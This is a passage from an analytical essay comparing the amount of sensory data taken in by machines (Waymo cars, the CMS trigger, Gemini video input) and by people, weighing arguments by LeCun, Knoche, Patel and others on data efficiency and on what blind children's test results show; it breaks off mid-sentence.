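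### A driverless car

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, equips its sixth-generation sensing system with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones (Waymo, 2024). The sensors have overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres away. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and a radar does so with radio waves.

The main camera sensor has 17 megapixels, according to Waymo (2026). The company's announcement gives no frame rate or bit depth, but the 30 frames and 12 bits of the earlier example provide a rough upper estimate if all 13 cameras have this sensor:

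13 × 17,000,000 × 12 × 30 ≈ 80 Gbit/s

A rate of 80 Gbit/s comes to 36 terabytes an hour. Technology Magazine (2026) reports only "terabytes of data every hour", and one terabyte an hour is 2.2 Gbit/s, so the true rate could be well below 80 Gbit/s. The lidars add little, since one that returned five million points a second at 50 bits per point would produce 250 Mbit/s, less than a twentieth of one camera's output.

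If video compression shrinks the car's 80 Gbit/s a hundredfold, about 800 Mbit/s remain, which is about 40 times the roughly 20 Mbit/s carried by a driver's two optic nerves. The true ratio may be several times smaller or larger, because a video stream keeps detail that the retina would discard, and the frame rate is a guess. The car also covers every direction at once, which a driver cannot do.

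Waymo designed its own chips to handle this stream. According to TechRepublic's *Alphabet's Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis*, they clean up the signals, reduce noise in dark scenes and combine the readings from the different sensors. They perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, or about 150,000 for each of the 6.6 billion pixels that the cameras in the estimate produce every second. That is ample, but the computer has to sit in the trunk and run off the vehicle's battery, according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026). Adding a camera therefore uses more power and computing time, in addition to its purchase price.

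The output is tiny by comparison. Suppose the computer sets the steering, brakes and motor 50 times a second, choosing among 100 levels for each:

3 × log₂ 100 × 50 ≈ 1,000 bits/s

The car's successive commands barely differ, so its behavioural throughput must be much lower still. Even at 1,000 bits per second, that throughput would be 80 million times smaller than the raw input. Zheng and Meister put the ratio for people at 100 million, also using a generous estimate of the input.

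### The trigger at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists collide protons, already has Bostrom's "millions of sensors". CMS, one of its two largest detectors, has more than a hundred million sensor channels. Bunches of protons cross inside it up to 40 million times a second, and each crossing leaves about a megabyte of data after the electronics have removed the channels that registered nothing. That is about 40 terabytes a second, or 320 Tbit/s, four thousand times the estimate for the car.

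No storage system could keep all of this, so CMS uses a trigger, a system that selects which crossings to save. Its first level, made of custom electronics, makes each selection within about four microseconds, while buffers on the detector hold the full data from the latest 160 or so crossings. The electronics receive only a coarse summary from the parts of the detector that measure energy and muons (heavier relatives of the electron), because reading out everything would take too long. They pass on about 100,000 crossings a second. A large cluster of computers then examines the full data from these, takes a few tenths of a second on each, and keeps a few thousand a second for later analysis.

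Physicists used to write most of the first level's rules by hand, such as a rule to keep any crossing that contains two muons above a certain momentum. Rules like this can miss collisions that nobody thought to look for, so in 2024 the CMS team added a learned filter called AXOL1TL to catch them. It is based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. The team trained it on ordinary crossings. An unusual crossing gets a code far from the typical ones, and the trigger keeps it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Only the half of the network that produces the code runs during data-taking. It runs on FPGAs and takes about 50 nanoseconds.

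The learned filter AXOL1TL uses a few dozen numbers, which give the momenta and directions of the main particles and particle jets in each crossing. These amount to perhaps a hundred bytes, out of roughly one million from each crossing. A new phenomenon that did not affect these numbers would get an ordinary score, and its data would be permanently lost.

The high input rate is still useful because the physicists are looking for rare events. In recent running, the collider produced a Higgs boson inside CMS about once a second. A detector that could examine only one crossing a second would have waited about a year to see one. People could not do the selection themselves, however many were employed. One person judging one crossing a second would need 463 days to get through a single second of data.

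### A multimodal model

The two systems above each do one job. A multimodal model, which takes in more than one kind of input, is closer to what Bostrom had in mind when he wrote about digital minds, but it takes in much less data. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a leading example. Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model and dates its general release to 10 November 2026.

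According to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, Gemini models by default take one frame of video a second and convert it into 66 tokens, or 258 at the higher resolution. Sound adds 32 tokens a second. If the video is 1080p at 30 frames a second, the model receives one frame in 30. Each token then represents about 31,000 pixels of that frame, a patch about 177 pixels square, or about 8,000 pixels at the higher setting. Counting the dropped frames, the lower setting provides one token for nearly a million pixels of the original video.

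A pixel count exaggerates the loss, because neighbouring pixels and frames are so alike and each token is a list of many numbers that can describe a good deal about its patch. But some of the loss is real. Google advises developers to use the higher setting for fine text and small details, and warns that the model may miss rapid motion. Under sampling theory, one frame a second can follow a repeating motion only if each cycle takes more than two seconds. A pedestrian who takes two steps a second completes a full stride every second, so each frame would catch the same pose and the legs would appear still. A human cone cell can follow changes up to 20 times a second. At its default settings, one of the strongest models of 2026 takes in less of a moving scene than a person watching the same video.

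Developers can raise the frame rate, but this fills the model's context window, the amount of input it can hold at once, sooner. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists a one-million-token window for Argon, a sibling of Carbon that Google released in September.

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens per second, with sound | Time to fill a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 98 | 2.8 hours |
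| 1 | 258 | 290 | 57 minutes |
| 30 | 66 | 2,012 | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 258 | 7,772 | 2 minutes |

Long inputs are expensive because of attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to each other. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j to get a weight,

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

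where d is the length of the lists. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Attention compares every pair of tokens, so n tokens require n² comparisons, or about half as many if each token looks only at earlier ones. An hour of video has 60 times as many tokens as a minute, so it needs 3,600 times as many comparisons. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so its computation grows only in proportion to n. Attention is therefore a small share of the computation for short inputs but most of it for very long ones. The chip must also keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory and fetch them again for each new token it generates.

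Engineers can reduce this computation by limiting how many tokens are compared. In Gemma 4, Google's family of downloadable models, most layers compare each token only with its recent neighbours, and the others cover the whole input, according to the model's page on Hugging Face. In the 31-billion-weight version, the local layers cover 1,024 tokens, while the whole window holds 256,000. When the window is full, a full layer compares each token with 128,000 earlier tokens on average, about 125 times as many as a local layer does. However, a local layer can't directly relate something in the first minute of a video to something in the last.

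### More sensors, same bottleneck

All three systems discard most of what reaches them, so a sceptic could object that more sensors would only give them more to discard. Google's results partly support this objection. In September 2026 it introduced a mode in which some of its smaller Gemini models choose which parts of a video to load, and whether to load frames, sound or a transcript. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, report that this mode used up to 88% fewer tokens and achieved up to 7% better accuracy than a fixed frame rate.

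However, part of the gain comes from the model's ability to inspect a chosen second at a much higher frame rate than the default, which reveals events that fixed sampling would have missed. The model needs the full recording to choose from, even though it reads little of it. People do something similar when they move their eyes around a scene. Discarding data is harmless, or even helpful, as long as the machine can identify which data matter. The trigger shows how much a machine can gain by choosing from a large stream.

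The objection is stronger against sensors that duplicate each other. Suppose n sensors measure the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their readings has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.1, ten sensors reduce the variance to 19% of the original and a hundred reduce it to 10.9%. A million sensors leave it at 10%, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that they share. Fog dims every camera on a car at the same time, so another camera helps little, but a radar helps because fog barely affects it. Waymo (2026) uses lidar for shape and distance, cameras for signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for speed and for seeing through rain and fog. The company has also cut the number of cameras by more than half since its previous generation, while improving the resolution of each.

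Engineers can also widen the bottlenecks in machines, whereas nobody knows how to raise the human limit of 10 bits per second. CMS is preparing an upgrade that will let the first level of its trigger pass 750,000 crossings a second instead of 100,000. The trigger will have 12.5 microseconds to make each decision and will be able to use data on particle tracks.

### People own sensors too

The Large Hadron Collider, telescopes, weather satellites and networks of earthquake sensors are human instruments, just as Geiger counters are. Their data are available to people as well as to machines.

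Defenders of the machine advantage can reply that only a machine can make decisions directly from sensor data, without a display for someone to read. The trigger is the clearest evidence, since its first level finishes before a signal could travel from a person's eye to the brain. Driving is a less extreme case. Waymo's engineers wrote in a company post, quoted by SiliconANGLE, that the car makes its decisions on board "within milliseconds". Waymo's remote helpers can also advise the car in unclear situations. The typical delay between a car and a helper in the United States is 150 milliseconds each way, according to Waymo, so an answer typically takes 300 milliseconds plus the helper's thinking time. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels more than four metres in 300 milliseconds.

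Machines can also act faster than people in some games. Zheng and Meister note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that organisers let programs play people at StarCraft through the same interface only if the programs are slowed to a rate of action that people can sustain. They also expect that once people no longer drive, engineers could rebuild roads for machines that process information at kilobits per second. For now, driverless cars use roads designed for human reaction times, which leaves much of their processing speed unused.

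A machine's owner can also run many copies, each watching a different stream. The computers in the second stage of the CMS trigger work this way. With 100,000 crossings arriving every second and a few tenths of a second spent on each, they must process tens of thousands at once. Waymo's cars are copies of a more complex system, each with its own sensors but all running the same trained software. The company says they drive millions of miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, two million miles a week would mean about 600 cars on the road at any time.

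Copies of a general model are cheap enough to process video in bulk. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million input tokens. At about 100 tokens a second, an hour of video is 360,000 tokens and costs 72 cents, or about $2.20 at the higher resolution, plus the cost of the model's output. Input from a thousand cameras would cost about $720 an hour at the lower resolution, about a tenth of what a thousand guards would earn at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Guards would notice quick movements that a model sampling one frame a second would miss, but they would also tire.

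A thousand copies of a model can watch a thousand scenes, but no single copy sees them all, and the same is true of a thousand human guards. The work is easy to divide when each stream can be handled separately, as with Waymo cars, which can each act on what they see without consulting the others. When a decision depends on all the streams together, some part of the system has to combine them, and that part has its own limit on how much it can take in. If each of the thousand copies sent a 20-token summary every minute, a coordinating model with a million-token context window could hold the last 50 minutes of summaries. It would have only the information in those summaries, just as a human manager of a thousand guards would have only what the guards reported.

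The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than Bostrom's, that machines have an advantage over people who read the data themselves. People who let a machine decide, as the physicists at CMS do, benefit from its speed and from running many copies of it without needing a faster brain.

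## Whether a child receives more data than an AI model

Sensory input guides the next action, but it also teaches. Its rate in bits per second, added up over time, gives the total amount of data a learner has received. For a child, this total is everything seen, heard and felt while awake, and for a language model it is mainly the text its developers train it on, called the corpus. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, former head of AI research at Meta and founder of AMI Labs, argues that a four-year-old has already received more data than the largest language models. Other writers estimate that people receive less data than the models, by a factor of up to a million.

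### LeCun's calculation

The argument became widely known in 2024, when LeCun gave it in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes (80 bits) per second:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes/s × 16,000 × 3,600 s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

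He assumed the model was trained on a corpus of 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. The child's total is more than 50 times larger, and a newborn would have received more data than the model after about 300 waking hours, or less than a month.

The assumed rate per fibre was too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, notes on a podcast where he repeated the calculation, compares his 20 megabytes per second with another estimate of 8.75 Mbit/s per eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both. This is close to Koch and colleagues' estimate. LeCun later lowered his figure to 1 byte per second per fibre in a New York University seminar, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), which reduced the child's total to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Corpora had also grown, so he counted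 3 × 10¹³ tokens at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's lead shrank from a factor of 58 to 1.3. LeCun gives the same figures in his slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), and still concludes that the child has seen more data, but the inputs are so rough that the result is effectively a tie.

LeCun's conclusion stayed the same after the ratio fell 45-fold, so the ratio can't have been its main support. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language has too little bandwidth for a machine to build a world model from it, meaning an internal model that predicts how the surroundings will change and what an action will do to them. Two years later he told an investor in his company, who published the interview as *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His remaining claim is about content,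 and it could be true whichever total is larger. Video shows how a stack of plates topples or how a sleeve catches on a door handle, and people seldom write such things down because everyone knows them.

The tie does support a different point of LeCun's. If the two totals are about equal, the common claim that a child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of a model's data is wrong, or at least applies only to words.

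### The same sum in bits of information

LeCun's later comparison puts two different quantities side by side. One byte per second is close to the information rate that Koch and colleagues measured, while three bytes per token is the raw size of a text file. Samuel Knoche corrects for this in the appendix to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He gives each fibre 10 bits per second. Because the two eyes see much the same scene, he counts the second eye as adding a fifth to the first instead of doubling it:

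1,000,000 × 10 bits/s × 1.2 = 12 Mbit/s

He follows the child to age 12, by which time it has been awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds:

12 × 10⁶ bits/s × 2 × 10⁸ s = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

For the text he takes 40 trillion tokens, the largest corpus among the open models he lists. A token is about four characters long, and at Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character it holds about 4 bits:

4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

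The child receives 15 times as much data as the model. Knoche thinks hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might double that ratio. The choice of training corpus matters about as much. Several of the models on his list were trained on only about 15 trillion tokens, which would raise the ratio to 40, while a corpus of 100 trillion would lower it to 6.

An earlier blog post, *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), turned the problem round and worked out how much information each waking second would have to bring for a three-year-old to draw level with Llama 65B, a language model of the time. The answer was 474,000 bits. With Knoche's corpus and a 12-year-old, the break-even rate is

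1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits ÷ 2 × 10⁸ s = 800,000 bits/s

If the child learns from more than 800,000 bits per second, it has had more material than the model. The optic nerves are well above that rate. The 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for deliberate behaviour are very far below it, and over 2 × 10⁸ seconds they come to

10 bits/s × 2 × 10⁸ s = 2 × 10⁹ bits

That is 250 megabytes, and the corpus contains 80,000 times as much. In this comparison, at least, the units agree, because both figures assume Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character.

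| Where the rate is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12, in bits | Child compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one eye's cones | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2,000 times more |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 160 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 times more |
| Optic nerves, Knoche's figure | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times more |
| Window of attention, at most | 3,600 | 7.2 × 10¹¹ | 220 times less |
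| Deliberate choices | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | 80,000 times less |

### Which rate matters for learning

The brain cannot learn from signals that the retina discards, so the upper limit on the visual data a child can learn from is the capacity of the optic nerves, not that of the cones.

The lower limit is much less clear, because learning doesn't have to involve deliberate action. If the visual cortex constantly predicts its own input and adjusts its synapses when the predictions are wrong, much as an artificial network adjusts its weights in training, it could learn from millions of bits per second that the person never notices or reports. Zheng and Meister's kitten example doesn't rule this out.

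The size of the brain is weak evidence for a higher rate. Knoche estimates that it has about 150 trillion synapses. At 10 bits per second, a 12-year-old would have some 75,000 synapses for every bit taken in, a huge surplus of storage. At 12 Mbit/s, the child would have received 16 bits per synapse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. A model of that size would receive 32 bits per weight from Knoche's corpus. The similarity between 16 and 32 may be a coincidence. Synapses also do more than store memories, and experience may have little influence on much of their arrangement.

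Counting in tokens changes the result again. Patel estimates that if sights and sounds were turned into tokens, a person would receive tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood. Google's rates for Gemini support his estimate. At 98 to 290 tokens per second of video with sound, a childhood of 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds comes to between 20 and 58 billion tokens. Even at 30 frames per second and the higher resolution, the total is only 1.6 trillion, a twenty-fifth of the corpus. Knoche writes in the body of his post that, counted in tokens, a child's non-verbal experience plausibly matches or exceeds the leading corpora. That would take about 200,000 tokens per second, so his calculation in bits is sounder.

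Counting in bits and counting in tokens give different answers because Gemini's encoding is so coarse. If the optic nerves' 12 Mbit/s were divided among 290 tokens per second, each token would carry about 41,000 bits, while a text token holds about 4. Counting in tokens assumes that nearly all the detail in those 41,000 bits is useless to a learner.

### Whether redundant data teach anything

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes that assumption openly in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). Branwen argues that the raw bit rate of the senses "is meaningless" because most of the input is so easy to predict. Someone looking at a computer screen in a room receives megabits every second but almost no new information. Estimates of an image's content usually come to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and small models learn images easily. In text-to-image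 models, the part that reads the text is often far larger than the part that generates the image.

Knoche's 12 Mbit/s isn't a raw bit rate, so the objection applies to it less directly. But it still includes redundancy, because neighbouring cells overlap and a child's bedroom looks much the same every evening. Compressing the stream by a further factor of 15 would eliminate the child's lead. That seems achievable, since video compression works well even though it treats every film as new, whereas a child looks at the same rooms and faces for years. Text would shrink too, since thousands of web pages repeat the same facts in slightly different words. Nobody knows how far either total would fall, so even when the child's data is measured at the optic nerve, it is uncertain whether the child or the model has received more.

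Lex Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun on his podcast, saying that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold more wisdom than a byte of video. LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, perhaps a simulated one, and that any environment is much richer than what people can express about it in words. A carpenter planning a joint can rotate the pieces mentally without using sentences.

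He also turns the charge of redundancy around. The visual data are redundant, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on one of his 2026 talks, but they are dense with how the world works. Self-supervised learning, the method behind language models and LeCun's own systems, needs redundancy. The trainer hides part of the data, and the network learns to predict the hidden part from the rest. No person has to label anything, but prediction is possible only if the parts depend on each other. For a stream cut into a past and a future, the amount of dependence is

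I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

A year of fair coin tosses has high entropy but no redundancy. Past tosses don't help predict future ones, so the entropy of the future is the same whether or not the past is known, and there is nothing to learn. A year of film of a blank wall has zero entropy in both cases, so there is nothing to learn from it either. In a film of bouncing balls, many continuations are possible, but the earlier frames narrow them down, and a network that learns to use those frames to predict what comes next has learned some physics.

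LeCun is therefore right that redundancy is no defect in training data, but a weaker form of Gwern's objection still holds. Once a child has worked out that dropped spoons fall, they learn almost nothing from the thousandth spoon, though it sends as many bits down the optic nerve as the first. The learnable structure in a stream grows far more slowly than the stream itself, so neither hours nor bytes measure it. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that learners with finite data do best at an intermediate level of redundancy. Below that level, compression destroys the structure they need, and above it the data become uniform. The theory is too general to show whether a child's data fall above or below that level.

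LeCun's own video models, which use a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), provide some evidence. During training, the system receives a clip and a damaged copy, turns each into a list of numbers that describes it abstractly, and learns to predict the full clip's list from the damaged copy's list. It doesn't have to fill in pixels, which suits a world that is only partly predictable. For example, a pen balanced on its tip will fall, but no one can foresee in which direction. LeCun says that after training on video without labels, the models can detect physically impossible events. If so, redundant video can teach at least some of the physics he has in mind.

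V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, according to the slides for LeCun's lecture at Brown. That is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. According to *Data-hungry World Models*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, such systems may need far more data than language models do. A chart that LeCun shows in his talks indicates that infants understand gravity and know that hidden objects still exist within their first 14 months, or fewer than 5,000 waking hours. The machine has therefore needed some 200 times more visual material than the child. However, the child has some help that the model lacks, since it can drop a spoon itself and look where it likes, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on footage that other people had chosen to film.

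### How much less data people need

The difference is far larger when measured in words. Frank (2023) estimated, as a rough upper limit, that the people around a child produce a million words a month, which gives 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by twenty. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is 200,000 times larger than the twenty-year-old's total. Patel also arrives at 200 million, from 2,000 words an hour, and compares it with corpora of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At the top of his range, the difference is close to a millionfold. Knoche puts a 12-year-old's total at 100 million words and calls this four orders of magnitude less than a leading corpus, but by his own figures it is more than five.

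Patel rejects the usual ways of explaining this away. He argues that evolution could not have done the training in advance, over billions of years, because the genome is far too small to hold the result. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. His figure is generous, since 3 billion DNA letters at 2 bits each need only 750 megabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good learning procedure and good goals, and that each brain still has to do its own learning. A head start from evolution also wouldn't explain why models still need so much data after their basic training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single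 practice problem. Patel also rejects sensory data as an explanation, because people born without sight or hearing are just as intelligent.

A further explanation is size. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has many times more synapses than any model has weights. Patel's reply uses the scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 and that takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

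L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The researchers' fit gave α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. The computing needed for training grows with N × D, and when developers divide it in the best way between weights and data, the weights' term A/N^α is β/α ≈ 0.82 times the data term B/D^β. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The weights' term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the error is back where it was. It reaches that value when the data shrink by a factor of

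1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. An infinitely large model would therefore save one of the five or six orders of magnitude, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

The formula describes models that are much smaller than a brain and train on their corpus about once, so it may not hold for a model with 150 trillion weights. Knoche points out that developers can reuse the same text up to four times with almost the same benefit as fresh text. Together, size and reuse might reduce the amount of fresh text needed by a factor of 34. That would still leave a factor of thousands unexplained, so Patel has the better argument if words are the right thing to count.

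Knoche rejects the count. He argues that most of the apparent inefficiency disappears when the two learners start from comparable positions, because a child who learns the word "zebra" is only attaching a label to a kind of thing it can already see. To show how much people rely on earlier learning, he cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game. With the usual graphics, players finished it in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that nobody could recognise a ladder, a key or a spike, players took more than twenty minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. A program that had never relied on such knowledge was largely unaffected by most of these disguises. Models that start with rich knowledge also learn quickly. A leading language model can read the documentation of an unfamiliar software tool once and then use the tool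 correctly, although it usually keeps what it learned only for that session.

He also cites EfficientZero V2, a program that learns an internal model of a game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly on others, such as *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore. It scored 100 points there, compared with about 70,000 for people. Gwern lists similar cases in which networks learn about as well as people or animals from the same small amount of data. These include models trained on about as much text as a child encounters, and a comparison of networks with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality. For Gwern, these results make it harder to explain why training a general model takes so much data. One possible explanation is that children choose what to learn from, which in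 theory could save enormous amounts of data. Gwern doubts this because children will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

Driving is the most common example. LeCun and Patel both note that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Knoche objects that the teenager has had nearly two decades of preparation, and Patel replies that even with 16 years of experience included, the person has used at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo or Tesla. Measured in hours, this holds for Tesla but not for Waymo's road driving. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by Knoche's count, which at 20 miles an hour is 10 million hours, or about 125 times as many, though the company adds billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its driving software, which at 30 miles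 an hour is about 4,000 times the teenager's waking hours.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who believes that brains learn from much less data than current algorithms, grants that the 30 hours of lessons and years of fleet data in his example aren't comparable. His point, he argued in reply to Knoche, was that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds and on YouTube and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche concedes that a few ideas are missing, but he thinks much of the trouble is that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger model related to EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

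### What each side expects

LeCun predicts that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they are on a good path to it, but will not have reached it. He has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. He has already become more positive about language models' ability in mathematics. The 2024 Harvard slides list reasoning, planning and maths among the things such models are not good for. The 2026 Brown slides open with the question of why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table, and in Gamble's interview he accepts that the models work well for coding and mathematics, where handling symbols is most of the reasoning. Neither field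 depends much on having observed the physical world, so the models' success in them does not refute his claim about it.

Those who think people learn from far less data disagree about what this implies for AI. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that human-level AI is a long way off, because nobody knows how to match human learning. Byrnes concludes that a much better algorithm exists but has yet to be discovered, and guesses that human-level AI could then run, and even train, on something like a single gaming graphics card. He bases the guess mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and partly on how little data it needs. Knoche expects neither outcome. In his view, the known ways of learning more from each example mostly require extra computing, so training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times the computing that the best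 consumer card can supply. If so, governments could still regulate AI through the computing it uses.

Patel thinks inefficient learning will hold back AI less than it would a person. Someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never start work. A company can train a model on that code once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. This works for common tasks that developers can train for in advance, but less well for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. Patel counts software engineering among those jobs, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

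## Whether extra senses make a mind or model more capable

A system could take in and use more information than a person without being more capable, so the sensing argument needs separate evidence that extra senses increase capability. Nobody has built two machines that are identical except that one has millions of extra sensors. Indirect evidence could come from people who grew up with far less sensory input than others, models trained with and without images, and animals and cars with different numbers of sensor types.

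### What blindness takes away

In his exchange with Knoche, Steven Byrnes used blindness to argue that abundant sensory data isn't what makes people intelligent. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reach the brain, though he hasn't double-checked the figure and says the method of calculating it is controversial. Yet he says that people born blind are basically as smart and competent as others, as are deafblind people, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense.

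His 99% is probably too high. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres and the two auditory nerves about 60,000, so at equal rates per fibre vision would supply 97% of the data from those two senses. Knoche's guess that the other senses together might match vision would cut its share to half. The difference matters to the argument. In the scaling law that Patel uses, where the exponent for data is 0.28, cutting the data to 1% multiplies the data term by

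100^0.28 ≈ 3.6

while cutting it to half multiplies it by only 1.2. Nobody has shown that brains follow this formula, but it suggests how large a deficit to look for. A loss of 99% should be obvious on almost any test, and a loss of half might not be.

Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020), in *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*, tested 249 children aged 6 to 16 in South Africa and Austria on two scales from a standard intelligence test. The average score is 100, and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. For the working-memory scale, children repeat strings of numbers and letters, sometimes in a different order. For the verbal scale, they define words, say what two words have in common, and answer questions about everyday life.

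| Group | Children | Working memory | Verbal comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 96 | 104.8 | 95.5 |
| Visually impaired | 89 | 107.7 | 82.6 |
| Blind | 64 | 118.6 | 83.0 |

Averaged over the two scales, the blind children scored 100.8 and the sighted children 100.2. This near tie is weaker support for Byrnes than it looks, because it depends on which scales the researchers chose. The blind children scored 14 points higher on one scale and 12 points lower on the other, and the researchers did not test spatial reasoning. The blind children all attended special schools and had no other disabilities, and in Austria their advantage in memory was small enough to be due to chance.

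Children with some sight did no better on the verbal tests than children with almost none, which is odd if verbal ability depends on the amount of visual data. Rindermann and colleagues expected the verbal weakness because blind children have less access to printed information. They attribute the memory advantage to practice, because a blind child can't glance back at a page or diagram and so has to remember more.

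Results from a less selected group are less encouraging. Correia, Bara and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of visual impairment severity on working memory and executive function*, tested 86 visually impaired patients of a Brazilian children's hospital. Among those aged 10 to 16, the group with severe impairment or blindness averaged 61 on verbal comprehension, against 81 for those with milder impairment. Their parents also rated them much lower on daily living skills. Their working memory scores were 12 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study had no sighted group, and the sample included children with infections and genetic syndromes that can damage the brain as well as the eyes. The children with the worst eyesight may therefore have scored lower because they had the most serious illnesses.

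Blind children also develop some abilities later. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026), a review of how the senses shape early thinking, reports that blind infants take several months to more than a year longer to show that they know an object still exists when they can't perceive it. One reason is that they have to track objects by sound, which comes and goes, so the task demands more memory. Sighted children usually understand by age four or five that another person can hold a false belief, but a study of 23 blind children found full mastery at about 11 or 12. Blind people find their way around a room as well as sighted people, but large, complex places such as shopping malls are harder for them because they have to piece together a layout that a sighted person takes in at once. Blind children do as well as sighted children or better at counting and mental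 arithmetic.

Language partly makes up for this. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* reports that the delay in understanding other people's beliefs shrank as children's language scores rose. Blind adults may even be better than sighted adults at understanding sentences with difficult grammar, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, perhaps because they can't rely on visual cues to what a speaker means.

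So Byrnes is roughly right about adults and about abstract abilities, but blindness is a greater disadvantage than he allows, especially in childhood. Someone who agrees with LeCun that a child's visual data rival a model's whole corpus could point out that the delays concern objects and space, which are what he thinks vision teaches. They could add that a blind child still handles cups, drops spoons and bumps into tables. But touch conveys much of the same physics at a far lower rate, so it is hard to argue that the rate itself is important.

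### What people born blind know about appearances

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but might take yellow for a kind of texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. They asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For every pair of animals, they calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups ranked all the pairs alike, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

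The obvious explanation is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. In that case they should know most about the features that are easiest to put into words. To measure this, the team asked sighted participants to describe their piles and calculated

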